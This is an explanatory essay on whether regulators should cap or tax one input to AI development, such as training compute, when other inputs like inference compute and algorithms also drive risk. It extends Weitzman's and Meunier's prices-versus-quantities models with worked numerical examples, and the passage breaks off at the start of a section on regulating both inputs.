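# Capping or taxing one input to AI development when several inputs drive risk

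## Inputs, risk and the choice between a cap and a tax

Developers build AI systems using computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and researchers' labour. A government that wants to lower the risks from AI can cap one of these inputs, which limits how much anyone may use, or tax it, which leaves the quantity to the developer. Economists have compared caps with taxes since the 1970s, mostly for pollution. The comparison is harder for AI because several inputs contribute to the same capability and a regulator can usually limit only some of them.

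If a regulator caps the compute used to train a model, developers can still improve their algorithms, gather better data, or run the finished model for longer on each problem. The cap may therefore reduce risk by less than the regulator hoped, and it may also make the risk harder to predict. A tax on the same compute might do better or worse on either count.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and continue to permit the use of existing models. The regime also limits research, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of that decline range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year, so a tenfold fall would take about two years at the low estimate and less than seven months at the high one. A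 threshold that catches every dangerous model today could therefore soon miss some of them, even if everyone complies.

### The inputs, and why regulators start with compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) counts compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs, and adds human talent, which is needed to produce and combine them. Data is what a model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures that turn data and compute into a capability, including the model's architecture and training method. Compute is the capacity of chips to carry out operations. Research compute is used for experiments and training, including the final training run, and inference compute is used to run the trained model. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute.

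Developers now use inference to make models more capable as well as to serve customers. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or produce many attempts from which the developer's software picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, says this sometimes costs nearly as much as a small training run, and describes current compute governance as "a governance of training". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) criticises laws that count only training compute, because inference also adds capability. It proposes a rough replacement, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a developer using a tenth of the training compute could reach the same score by using ten times the inference compute. Measurements would be needed to show whether real systems trade off at a similar rate.

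Sastry and colleagues point to four properties of compute as reasons to begin with it. One is that large amounts are detectable, since a frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, identifies such buildings on satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and substations, and searches permitting documents when the images do not settle the address. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the resulting public database, which covers power, compute and construction dates for major sites. An outsider with no legal powers can therefore do a fair part of the detecting.

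Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, and a chip that one developer is occupying is unavailable to others. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and have a rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses sales by five main vendors to put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Few firms supply compute. TSMC manufactures the large majority of advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

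The other inputs are harder to cap or tax. Anyone with a copy of a published algorithm can make another at almost no cost, and the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Talent has no agreed unit of measurement. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs as follows, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
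|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

The "High" ratings in that column are slightly too generous to compute, because they fit training much better than inference. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a single cluster of only a few. A count of chips also does not show what they are being used for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives outside estimates for five frontier developers, but combines research, training and inference in a single figure for each. A regulator who wants to cap or tax training alone needs some information about the work done inside the data centre. A tax on chips is simpler to collect and applies to every use of them.

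The effect of a compute limit also depends on the unit it uses. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes total operations, the number of calculations a project performs, from hardware capacity, the number its chips can perform each second. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but a hardware capacity equal to about 50 H100s. A limit on hardware might therefore have stopped its development, while a limit on operations would not have. However, about half of the 36 algorithmic improvements the paper catalogues fit under a hardware cap as tight as eight H100s.

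### Caps, taxes and tradable permits

A cap, or quota, limits the quantity of an input that may be used. A tax is a charge per unit. A tradable permit is a right to use one unit under a total cap, and developers can buy and sell these permits. The legal scholar Shi-Ling Hsu, in *Prices versus quantities*, traces the tax to the economist A. C. Pigou and the permit market to J. H. Dales. Hsu explains that the regulator sets the price under a tax and the quantity under a permit system, leaving the other to vary. Permit prices can change a lot, as when American permits for sulphur dioxide fell from $326 to $65 in less than two years.

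Tradable permits improve on fixed individual quotas because they go to the developers who value them most. A developer with a promising experiment can buy permits from a developer without one, and the total stays at the level the regulator set. Some proposals add a price collar, under which the regulator buys permits back when the price drops to a floor and issues more when it reaches a ceiling. The cap then works like a tax at the floor and the ceiling.

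Trading permits leaves the total harm unchanged only if the unit one party gives up would have done as much damage as the unit the other gains. According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed quotas may work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. This objection applies to a market in which developers could exchange training permits for inference permits, but much less to a market in identical chip-hours.

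### Size and spread, substitution and correlation

Expected risk is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The variability of risk is how widely those outcomes spread around that average. For example, one road to the airport might always take 30 minutes, while another takes 10 or 50 with equal odds. Both average 30 minutes, so a traveler with hours to spare can take either. A traveler whose flight closes in 40 minutes should take the first road, because the second has an even chance of making them miss the flight. A rule on AI inputs can likewise lower the average harm while widening the spread, or raise the average while narrowing the spread.

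Substitution and correlation are also easy to confuse, since both make two quantities move together or apart. Two inputs are substitutes if having less of one makes the other more valuable to the developer, and complements if it makes the other less valuable. Coffee and tea are substitutes, so a café that runs out of coffee sells more tea. Ice cream and sunscreen sales are correlated because hot weather raises demand for both, but taking ice cream off the shelves would not change sunscreen sales.

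The common causes that move AI inputs together are demand shocks, which are unforeseen changes in how much an input is worth to developers. A sudden rush of customers, for example, might raise the value of both training and inference compute in the same month. If a cap on training compute makes longer inference more valuable, the inputs are substitutes, and the resulting rise in inference compute is leakage. Two inputs can be substitutes and also be subject to the same demand shocks. They are not substitutes in this sense merely because a different mix of them can reach the same capability. A cap on training compute may leave a developer with a weaker model that gains little from extra running time, in which case the cap lowers the value of inference compute and the two inputs are complements.

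### Weitzman's result for one input

The standard comparison of caps and taxes is the economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Weitzman thought that other economists' general preference for prices had little theoretical basis. A regulator who knew everything could get the same outcome by setting the right price or the right quantity. Any advantage of one instrument over the other must therefore come from what the regulator does not know when setting the rule, and it lasts only until the regulator can revise the rule.

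Let *x* be the amount of an input that developers use. One more unit is worth

a + u − bx

to them. The slope *b* measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as they use more. The shock *u* averages zero and has variance *s*²; developers learn its value, and the regulator has to act before it is known. One more unit also does damage of

d + kx

where *k* is the damage slope, the rate at which the harm from an extra unit grows as the total grows.

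Under a cap, the regulator picks the quantity *q* at which the expected value of one more unit equals its damage, so that *a* − *bq* = *d* + *kq*. Developers then use *q* whatever the shock. Under a tax, the best the regulator can do is to charge *t* = *a* − *bq*, which yields *q* on average. Developers buy until another unit is worth exactly the tax, and so they use

x = q + u/b.

The tax therefore gives the same average quantity as the cap, with a variance of *s*²/*b*² around it. That flexibility is worth something to developers, who use more when the input is worth more. Their expected gain, before tax payments, is *s*²/(2*b*). (The tax itself is a transfer to the government and drops out.) But the swings also raise expected damage, by *ks*²/(2*b*²). Subtracting the damage from the gain leaves the expected advantage of the tax over the cap:

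s²(b − k)/(2b²).

Weitzman wrote the result in terms of the costs and benefits of a good such as clean air, but the algebra is the same. The tax is better when *b* exceeds *k*, the cap is better when *k* exceeds *b*, and a larger variance widens any gap between them.

For example, suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 0, and the shock is +1 or −1 with equal odds, so that *s*² = 1. Suppose also that *a* is chosen so that the best cap is 4 units in both cases.

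| | k = 0.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Use under the cap | 4 | 4 |
| Tax per unit | 2 | 8 |
| Use under the tax | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 |
| Developers' expected gain from the tax | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra expected damage under the tax | 0.25 | 1 |
| Advantage of the tax | +0.25 | −0.5 |

The right-hand column shows why steep damage favours the cap. With *k* = 2, a good year for developers brings a fifth unit into use, which does 9 of damage, while a bad year takes the fourth unit out of use, which saves only 7. Good and bad years are equally common, so the variation adds harm on average. With *k* = 0.5, the same two units do 2.25 and 1.75 of damage, and the benefit to developers outweighs this smaller gap. Variability in the input raises expected risk wherever each extra unit does more damage than the last, even for a regulator who does not mind variability in itself.

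Weitzman's extreme case is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, because some could do it far more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight is efficient but reckless, because airlines may supply too few planes. At the other extreme, if every unit of an input does the same harm (*k* = 0), the regulator can set a tax equal to that harm and let developers choose how much to use.

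The slope *b* matters as much as *k*. When *b* is large, developers want nearly the same amount at any price, so the choice of instrument hardly matters. But a slight misjudgement of demand sends the quantity under a tax far off target if *b* is small, as it would be for a developer who can always find a use for another thousand chips at nearly the same return. With *k* = 0.5, cutting *b* from 1 to 0.25 turns the tax's advantage of 0.25 into a disadvantage of 2, and at *b* = 0.1 the disadvantage is 20. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice more often than quantities can, so a planner unsure of both slopes has some reason to prefer the quantity.

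With several developers, the type of cap matters. Suppose there are five equal developers with independent shocks, and the damage slope is the steep one, 2. Their shocks partly cancel, so total use under a tax varies much less than it did with one developer. By Weitzman's formula, the tax now beats five fixed quotas by 0.3, whereas with one developer it lost to a cap by 0.5. It still loses to tradable permits by 0.1, because permits hold the total fixed and also direct the input to the developers who value it most. If all five developers experience the same shocks, nothing cancels and the single-developer figures apply again. Developers with similar technology and similar customers are probably closer to that case.

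The slope rule also holds with several governments. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, considers jurisdictions that harm one another and act strategically. He finds that when their uncertainties are independent, each should choose between a tax and a cap by comparing its own two slopes.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The formula assumes that the cap binds, meaning that developers would use more without it. In the table's left-hand column they would want 5 or 7 units, so a cap of 4 always binds. A shock of −3 would reduce their demand to 3 units, so the cap would have no effect, while the tax of 2 would still cut their use to 1. Pollution markets have come close to this. During the financial crisis, emissions fell by 6.6% in the United States and 7.2% in the European Union, and permit prices in a scheme for power plants in the north-eastern states dropped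 by 30% within three months in 2009. Hsu argues that a year is wasted when emissions fall below the cap, because polluters have no reason to cut further, whereas a tax still gives them one. In a boom, the argument favours the cap.

Straight-line curves are another simplification. Weitzman defended them as a local approximation that works when the uncertainty is small. They fit poorly where damage has a kink, as in his example of the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming. If a dangerous capability appeared at a particular level of compute, damage would jump there and no single value of *k* would describe it. Near such a jump, the case for a cap is stronger than the formula suggests if the regulator knows roughly where the jump is. Uncertainty about how strongly developers respond to a price also weakens the case for a tax. In Weitzman's extension, the damage term is multiplied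 by one plus the variance of that response, measured relative to its average. With *k* = 0.5, a variance of 1 cancels the tax's advantage.

For AI, the weakest assumption seems to be that damage does not depend on the shock. An algorithmic discovery may make each chip more valuable to its owner and more dangerous to everybody else. Under a tax, developers would then use more compute just as it became more dangerous. Weitzman covered this case in a footnote, where the tax's advantage falls by the covariance between the benefit and damage shocks divided by *b*. In the example with *k* = 0.5, a covariance of 0.25 reduces the advantage to zero. A negative covariance increases the tax's advantage, as when developers want more compute to run safety tests.

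Kang (2026), also titled *Prices vs. Quantities*, drops the assumption more thoroughly. In its model, users differ in how much harm each unit of their consumption does. The regulator knows the average harm but not whether the users with the highest demand are the most harmful. It may choose any schedule of prices, and it judges each policy by its worst case. The best policy for a harmful good is then a simple ceiling on quantity. If the regulator knows the direction of the link between demand and harm, a uniform tax can be best instead. The case for a ceiling depends heavily on the worst-case standard, which a regulator with a believable estimate of the link would not need.

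The remaining assumption is that there is a single input. Weitzman's paper covers several goods, but each is under a price or a quota, and the cost of producing each depends only on its own quantity. Neither condition holds when a regulator caps training compute and leaves the other inputs free. A cap of 4 units still fixes training compute at 4, but it no longer fixes the damage, because inference compute and algorithms continue to respond to their own shocks. The result for two inputs depends on whether the free input is a substitute for the capped one and on how strongly their shocks are correlated.

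## Theory of limiting one input while a second is left free

Guy Meunier's *Prices versus quantities in the presence of a second, unpriced, externality* (2018) extends Weitzman's comparison to two goods that cause harm together, when the regulator can cap or tax only one of them. Unforeseen shocks can change how much people value each good. The goods may be substitutes or complements for their users. They may also interact in the harm they do, as when two pollutants do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, which Meunier calls a "cocktail effect".

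The best-known case is carbon leakage in climate policy, where a country limits emissions from its own factories but its customers may then import more from factories abroad. Meunier (2015), in *Prices vs. quantities in presence of a second, unpriced, externality*, used leakage as the example in an earlier version of the analysis. For AI, the regulated input might be training compute, and the unregulated one might be inference compute, algorithms or data.

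Without uncertainty, a cap and a tax would still be equivalent when a second good is unregulated. With uncertainty they differ, in a way that Weitzman's model does not cover. Meunier's main finding is that a cap on one good does not hold damage constant, because damage still varies with demand for the unregulated good. Comparing the instruments therefore requires two extra terms. The first is the variance of the unregulated good's quantity, which the choice of instrument can raise or lower. The second is the correlation between the two goods' quantities under a tax, which is absent under a cap because the capped quantity does not change.

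### Leakage and the average level of risk

A simple version of the model makes these effects easier to see. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates for AI. Let *x₁* be training compute and *x₂* inference compute. One more unit of training is worth

a₁ + u₁ − x₁ − gx₂

to developers, after they have paid for it, and one more unit of inference is worth

a₂ + u₂ − x₂ − gx₁.

*g* measures how much a unit of one input lowers the value of the other. It is positive for substitutes and negative for complements, and it lies between −1 and 1. The shocks *u₁* and *u₂* each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is *r*. Damage depends on total compute, so one more unit of either kind does damage of *d* + *k*(*x₁* + *x₂*), where *k* is again the damage slope.

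Nothing limits inference, so developers add to it until another unit is worth no more than it costs. They therefore use

x₂ = a₂ + u₂ − gx₁.

Each unit cut from training raises inference by *g* units. This leakage is the same on average under a cap or a tax. Suppose *g* = 0.2 and developers would use 10 units of each input without regulation. A cap of 5 on training then raises inference to 11 on average, so the total falls by 4 units even though training falls by 5. If the inputs are complements and *g* = −0.2, the same cap lowers inference to 9 on average, and the total falls by 6.

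The regulator should allow for this when setting the tax. In Meunier's analysis, the best available tax starts with the harm from one more unit of the regulated good. It then adds the harm from one more unit of the free good, multiplied by the change in the free good that a unit of the regulated good causes. If another unit of either input does 10 of harm, the tax on training is 8 with *g* = 0.2 and 12 with *g* = −0.2. If a unit of inference instead did 60 of harm and a unit of training 10, then with *g* = 0.2 each unit removed from training would prevent 10 of harm but add 0.2 units of inference, which would do 12. A cap on training would then increase the total harm, and Meunier's formula would give a small subsidy instead of a tax.

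Leakage could be much larger than 20% in the short run. A developer that already owns its chips can move them from training to inference within hours. If it has a use for the extra inference, a limit on training may leave its total compute unchanged. Over a few years the developer can buy fewer chips, so leakage should fall.

Economists who study pollution have tried to predict leakage. Cameron (2025), in *Mind the Market*, applied a test from competition law to four products in the steel and cement industries. The test is whether a hypothetical single seller of a product in one country would profit from a small, lasting price rise. If too many buyers would switch to imports, domestic and imported goods belong to the same market, and a limit on domestic production is likely to cause leakage. An equivalent test for AI would estimate how much more inference developers would buy after a small,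 lasting rise in the price of training compute.

### Variability under each instrument

If the regulator caps training at *q*, then *x₂* = *a₂* + *u₂* − *gq*, and only *u₂* varies. Inference has a variance of 1, and so does the total, because training is fixed.

A tax of *t* lets developers adjust both inputs. They use training until another unit is worth exactly the tax, and so the two quantities satisfy

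x₁ + gx₂ = a₁ + u₁ − t

gx₁ + x₂ = a₂ + u₂.

Solving the pair shows how far each quantity departs from its average. Training moves by (*u₁* − *gu₂*)/(1 − *g*²), and inference by (*u₂* − *gu₁*)/(1 − *g*²). Adding the two gives a movement of (*u₁* + *u₂*)/(1 + *g*) in the total. The variance of inference is therefore

(1 + g² − 2gr)/(1 − g²)²

and the variance of the total is

2(1 + r)/(1 + g)².

The tax *t* appears in neither expression. A higher tax lowers the average amount of training but doesn't change how strongly developers respond to shocks.

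The welfare comparison follows Weitzman's steps. After inference has adjusted, the value of one more unit of training moves with *u₁* − *gu₂*, which has a variance of 1 + *g*² − 2*gr*. The same value falls by 1 − *g*² for every unit of training that developers add. Putting these into Weitzman's expression for the benefit of flexibility, *s*²/(2*b*), gives developers' expected gain from a tax:

(1 + g² − 2gr)/(2(1 − g²)).

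The extra expected damage under a tax is *k*/2 times the difference between the two variances of the total. The tax is therefore better when

(1 + g² − 2gr)/(1 − g²) > k[2(1 + r)/(1 + g)² − 1].

If *g* and *r* are both zero, this reduces to Weitzman's rule, under which the tax is better for any *k* below 1. The table gives the value of *k* below which the tax is better in several other cases. Under a cap, the variance of inference and the variance of the total are both 1 in every row.

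| g | r | Variance of inference under a tax | Variance of the total under a tax | Tax is better if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 2.22 | 0.68 |
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 5.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.32 | 0.78 | any value |

When substitution is weak and the shocks are unrelated, the value of *k* above which a cap is better than a tax nearly triples. A regulator who ignored inference and followed the one-input rule would choose a cap at *k* = 2, where a tax is better by 0.15. With a correlation of 0.6 between the shocks, the same regulator would make the opposite error, choosing a tax for values of *k* between 0.68 and 1, where a cap is better.

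The mistake causes the largest loss when the inputs are complements. With *g* = −0.2, *r* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8, the one-input formula gives the tax an advantage of 0.1 over the cap, while the two-input calculation gives it a disadvantage of 0.93. A boom raises the value of both inputs, and each then raises the value of the other, so total compute is five times as variable under the tax as under the cap.

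With *k* = 1, which instrument is better depends on whether the two quantities move together under the tax. The tax does better than the one-input rule predicts if they tend to move in opposite directions, because their swings partly cancel, and worse if they tend to move in the same direction. The tax is the better instrument when the correlation between the shocks, *r*, is below 2*g*/(1 + *g*²), which is 0.38 when *g* = 0.2 and 0.88 when *g* = 0.6. Strong substitutes can therefore favour a tax even when their shocks are quite closely correlated.

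### A steadier free input and a less steady total

In the row with *g* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.6, inference compute varies less under a tax than under a cap, but total compute varies more. Suppose a rush of customers raises both shocks by 1. Under the cap, training is fixed and inference rises by 1, so the total rises by 1. Under the tax, developers also buy more training, which substitutes for some inference. Inference therefore rises by only 0.83, but training also rises by 0.83, so the total rises by 1.67.

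Now suppose that *g* = 0.6 and the value of inference rises by 1 while the value of training stays the same. Under the cap, inference and the total again both rise by 1. Under the tax, developers shift from training to inference, so training falls by 0.94, inference rises by 1.56, and the total rises by only 0.63. The free input therefore varies more under the tax than under the cap, but the total varies less.

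For substitutes with equal slopes and equally large shocks, no values of *g* and *r* allow a tax to steady both quantities. A tax steadies inference only if the correlation between the shocks is high enough, and the total only if it is low enough. At *g* = 0.2, the correlation has to be above 0.30 for inference and below −0.28 for the total. A regulator therefore has to know whether the danger comes mostly from one input or from the total.

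Meunier claims that correlated demand for weak substitutes strengthens the case for a tax, but the 2015 version adds the condition that the harm from the *unregulated* good must have a steep slope. If inference alone caused steeply rising harm, the tax in the third row of the table would be better than a cap at any slope, because it would reduce the variance of inference to 0.87 as well as giving developers flexibility. If harm depends on total compute, a cap is better than the same tax once *k* exceeds 0.68. For AI, the claim would apply to harms that grow with the number of copies of a model running at once, such as automated fraud, but much less to harms that depend on training and inference together.

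In the bottom row of the table, a tax is better however steep the damage is. Meunier finds this result for goods that do identical harm, like carbon dioxide emitted at home and abroad, if demand for the unregulated good is very uncertain and the goods are moderate substitutes. The taxed good then acts as a buffer, because its use falls when use of the free good rises. In the simple model with unrelated shocks of equal size, *g* has to exceed 0.41 for a tax to have this advantage. Much weaker substitution is enough if the free input is harder to predict. With *g* = 0.2, no correlation, and a variance of 9 for the shock to inference, the total has a variance of 9 under a cap and 6.9 under a tax.

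Substitution can also be too strong for a tax to steady the total. Suppose only inference is uncertain, and the value of another unit of training falls by half a unit, rather than a full unit, with each unit developers add. At *g* = 0.5, training falls by as much as inference rises, so a tax keeps the total constant. At *g* = 0.65, training falls by much more than inference rises, and the total swings almost twice as widely under the tax as under the cap, in the opposite direction.

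A tax has this advantage only while the regulator cannot adjust the cap in time. Newell and Pizer, in *Indexed regulation*, studied carbon caps that move with a country's GDP and found neither the indexed nor the fixed cap clearly better across countries. A training cap that fell by one unit whenever inference rose by one would hold the total steady whatever *g* and *r* were. But the regulator would need prompt, reliable figures for inference, the input it could not limit.

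The second input is often regulated only partly or badly. *Price versus Quantity versus Hybrid Regulation in the Presence of Co-pollutants* derives rules for choosing a tax, permits or a mix for one pollutant when another is already regulated, perhaps inefficiently. In the simple model, an existing fixed tax on inference would change the average level of inference but none of the numbers in the table. A hard limit on inference, such as an electricity shortage, would stop it from varying or leaking, so Weitzman's original rule would apply again. Ambec and Coria (2011) go further in *Prices vs Quantities with Multiple Pollutants* and choose the instruments for two pollutants together.

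Other complications can change Weitzman's rule by similar amounts. *Prices vs Quantities in a Second-best Setting* (Quirion, 2005) considers policies that must also meet an acceptability constraint. When that constraint binds, a tax remains better even if the marginal benefit curve for cutting pollution is 50% steeper than the marginal cost curve, which is equivalent to *k* = 1.5 when *b* = 1.

### Correlation between value and harm

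The results with two inputs are closely related to an earlier one in Robert Stavins's *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (1996). Stavins showed that uncertainty about the benefits of cutting pollution can matter a lot for the choice of instrument when it is correlated with uncertainty about the costs. Economists had generally held that uncertainty about benefits did not matter for this choice, and Weitzman had covered the correlated case only in a footnote.

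Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, states the criterion compactly. Let *W* be the damage slope divided by the slope of the value to users, *k*/*b*. Let *λ* be the amount by which the harm from one more unit rises, on average, when its value to users rises by 1. A tax is better only if

1 − 2λ > W.

With *λ* = 0, this is Weitzman's rule. With *λ* = 0.3, the damage slope has to be below 0.4 times the value slope for a tax to win. With *λ* above 0.5, a cap wins even if marginal damage is constant (a damage slope of zero), which is the case that most favors a tax when there is a single input and no correlation. Stranlund (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, likewise found that constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best policy once the uncertainties are correlated.

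Stavins took the correlation as given, whereas Meunier models a possible source of it. The unregulated good affects both the value of the regulated good and the harm it does, so value and harm are correlated even if nothing else connects them. According to Meunier, Stavins had suggested that a complementary pollutant could cause positive correlation but had not counted all the harm that pollutant does.

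The simple model makes the link exact. A unit of training adds 1 − *g* to total compute after leakage. The shock to its harm is therefore *k*(1 − *g*)*u₂*, while the shock to its value is *u₁* − *gu₂*. The covariance between them is

k(1 − g)(r − g).

The covariance is positive and favours the cap when the correlation of the shocks (*r*) exceeds the degree of substitution (*g*), and it is negative and favours the tax when *g* exceeds *r*. In the row where both are 0.6, the covariance is zero, but the limit on *k* still rises. Leakage makes the damage from an extra unit of training increase more slowly, which alone would raise the limit to 6.25. Developers who can adjust inference also have a flatter demand for training, which reduces the limit to 4.

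Karp argues that costs and damages should normally be assumed to be positively correlated, at least for pollutants that accumulate. If cutting emissions is unexpectedly expensive this year, it will probably be expensive next year too. More pollution will then build up, which makes each tonne emitted today more harmful. A comparable argument for AI would need persistent demand shocks and a harm that accumulates. Harm from algorithms may accumulate, since a discovery remains available after the experiment that produced it, while an hour of inference usually has less lasting effect.

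### Risk as a product of two inputs

All the cases in the table add training and inference together, but risk may depend on their product. Algorithmic efficiency is the clearest example of one input multiplying another, because doubling it lets the same chips do what twice as many did before. The score in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* also depends on a product when its weights are equal, because the sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute is the logarithm of their product.

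Suppose risk is *x₁* times *x₂*, and the inputs are neither substitutes nor complements, though their shocks may be correlated. Under a cap of *q* on *x₁*, the mean and standard deviation of risk are *q* times those of *x₂*. Under a tax, expected risk is the product of the two inputs' averages plus their covariance. The covariance enters because large amounts of one input tend to coincide with large amounts of the other.

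For example, suppose the shocks are normally distributed and *x₂* averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Under a tax, *x₁* also has a standard deviation of 2, and its correlation with *x₂* is 0.6. Without regulation, *x₁* would average 20, so a cap of 10 almost always binds.

| Rule on the first input | Expected risk | Standard deviation of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Tax that gives an average of 10 | 102.4 | 36 |
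| Cap at 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Tax that gives an average of 5 | 52.4 | 28 |

At an average of 10, expected risk is only 2.4% higher under the tax than under the cap, but its spread is about 80% larger. The chance that risk exceeds 150 is about 1 in 10 under the tax and about 1 in 160 under the cap. A regulator trying to avoid a disaster would therefore strongly prefer the cap, while one who worried only about average harm would have little reason to prefer it.

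The 2.4 is Stavins's covariance term. One more unit of the first input does harm equal to the current amount of the second, regardless of how much of the first input developers already use. The damage slope is therefore zero, and under Weitzman's one-input rule a tax would be better. If a unit of risk counts the same as a unit of value to developers, and the slope *b* is 1, the flexibility of the tax is worth 2 to them. But the tax also adds 2.4 of expected harm, so the cap is better by 0.4. Karp's form of the rule gives the same answer, since *λ* is 0.6. With a correlation of 0.4, the extra harm would be 1.6 and the tax would be better.

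When risk is the product of the two inputs, tightening the cap on the first from 10 to 5 halves the exposure to the second. An unexpected extra 2 units of the second input adds 20 to the risk under the looser cap and 10 under the tighter one. If risk were the sum *x₁* + *x₂*, its standard deviation would be 2 under either cap, because limiting the first input would not change the second. With a product, a tax that achieves the same average reduction as the tighter cap lowers the spread much less, from 36 to 28. Most of the remaining spread comes from variation in the taxed input, which the large average of the second input magnifies.

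A tighter cap reduces the absolute increase in risk from a surprise in the second input, but not the proportional increase. Doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the risk under either cap. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett reports, about two to eight months of progress would cancel the effect of halving the cap. If harm grew with the logarithm of the product, the effects of the two inputs would again be additive, and a tighter cap would offer no protection against surprises in the second.

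Substitution also changes the ranking of the tax and the cap when risk is the product of the two inputs. Meunier finds that a cocktail effect strengthens the case for a tax when the two quantities are negatively correlated, as they tend to be for substitutes. In the simple model with *g* and *r* both at 0.6 and shocks with a standard deviation of 2, the covariance of the quantities is −3.75. If both inputs average 10, expected risk is 96.25 under the tax and 100 under the cap. The standard deviation of risk is still higher under the tax, at 23.5 against 20, so the choice depends on how much weight the regulator gives to expected risk and to its spread.

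### Caps that bind on only some developers

The calculations so far assume that the cap binds regardless of the shock. Karp makes the same assumption and warns that a quota close to the unregulated average would often not bind. If demand for training averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a cap of 10 has no effect half the time. Average use falls only to 9.2, and the standard deviation falls to about 1.2, whereas a cap that always binds would reduce it to zero.

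A cap on each developer's compute usually constrains only the largest developers. Suppose five developers would use 20, 14, 8, 5 and 3 units of training compute. A cap of 10 each reduces the total from 50 to 36. A tax of 2.8 per unit would achieve the same total if the marginal value of compute to each developer falls by 1 with each extra unit, because each would then cut its use by 2.8. By the usual triangle measure, developers lose 58 in value under the cap and 19.6 under the tax. The loss is much smaller under the tax because the cuts are spread across all five developers.

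That comparison counts every unit equally. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, the largest developer's use matters more than the total. The cap cuts that developer's use from 20 to 10, while the tax of 2.8 cuts it only to 17.2. A tax high enough to cut it to 10 would stop the three smallest developers from training at all and would cost 149. A cap that binds on only two developers may therefore be well targeted when the risk comes from the frontier.

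The ceiling that Kang recommends for harmful goods also restricts only those who would otherwise exceed it. Whether a uniform tax would do better depends on which users do the most harm per unit. In Kang's main example, vaccination, a uniform subsidy works well if the people keenest to be vaccinated are also the ones whose vaccination protects others most. For a harmful good the condition is reversed, so a uniform tax works well if the heaviest users do the least harm per unit. Frontier developers are the heaviest users and probably do the most harm per unit, which favours a ceiling.

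Partial coverage also weakens the cap's control over variability. Suppose five developers of equal weight face the same shocks, with *g* = 0.2, *r* = 0.6 and inputs that add. If the cap binds on all five, total compute has a standard deviation of 5. If it binds on only two, the other three respond to shocks in both inputs as if there were no rule, and the standard deviation rises to 6.3. A tax on all five gives a standard deviation of 7.5.

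Developers exempt from the cap may also expand, because customers and researchers can move to them from the capped developers. Leakage therefore occurs between firms as well as between inputs. Meunier's model covers this case if *x₁* is compute at developers subject to the rule and *x₂* is compute at those who are exempt, perhaps because they are in another country. As with carbon emissions, a unit of compute may do the same harm in either place. Highly correlated shocks favour the cap, while strong competition for the same customers and great uncertainty about foreign demand favour the tax.

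With tradable permits, the limit would affect every developer in the scheme, since even a small one could sell a permit it did not use. But the permit market works poorly when there are few developers. In Karp's model, each buyer understates its demand to hold down the permit price. With five buyers, their bids respond to changes in the input's value only three-quarters as strongly as in a perfectly competitive market, and with three buyers only half as strongly. The permits therefore do not all go to the developers who value them most.

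Karp proposes a "smart tax" whose rate rises with total use. This discourages developers from all expanding at once in a boom, which they can do under a constant tax and which is that tax's main weakness when shocks are correlated. A smart tax is impractical for thousands of small polluters, who would have to predict total use before they knew their own rate. A handful of large developers could predict it more easily, but if risk also depends on inference, a rate based only on training compute would not reflect all of the risk.

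## Theory of regulating both inputs and of not knowing how they interact

A government that could measure inference compute as well as training compute could tax both, cap both, or tax one and cap the other. Ambec and Coria compare these three policies for a firm that emits two pollutants. They find that taxing one and capping the other can be best even when the two pollutants cost the same to cut and do the same harm.

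### Two taxes, two caps, or one of each

Ambec and Coria's quantities are reductions in pollution, so they need some care in translation. Let *q₁* and *q₂* be the amounts by which the firm cuts each pollutant. The cuts cost it

mq₁²/2 + mq₂²/2 + ωq₁q₂ + θ(q₁ + q₂).

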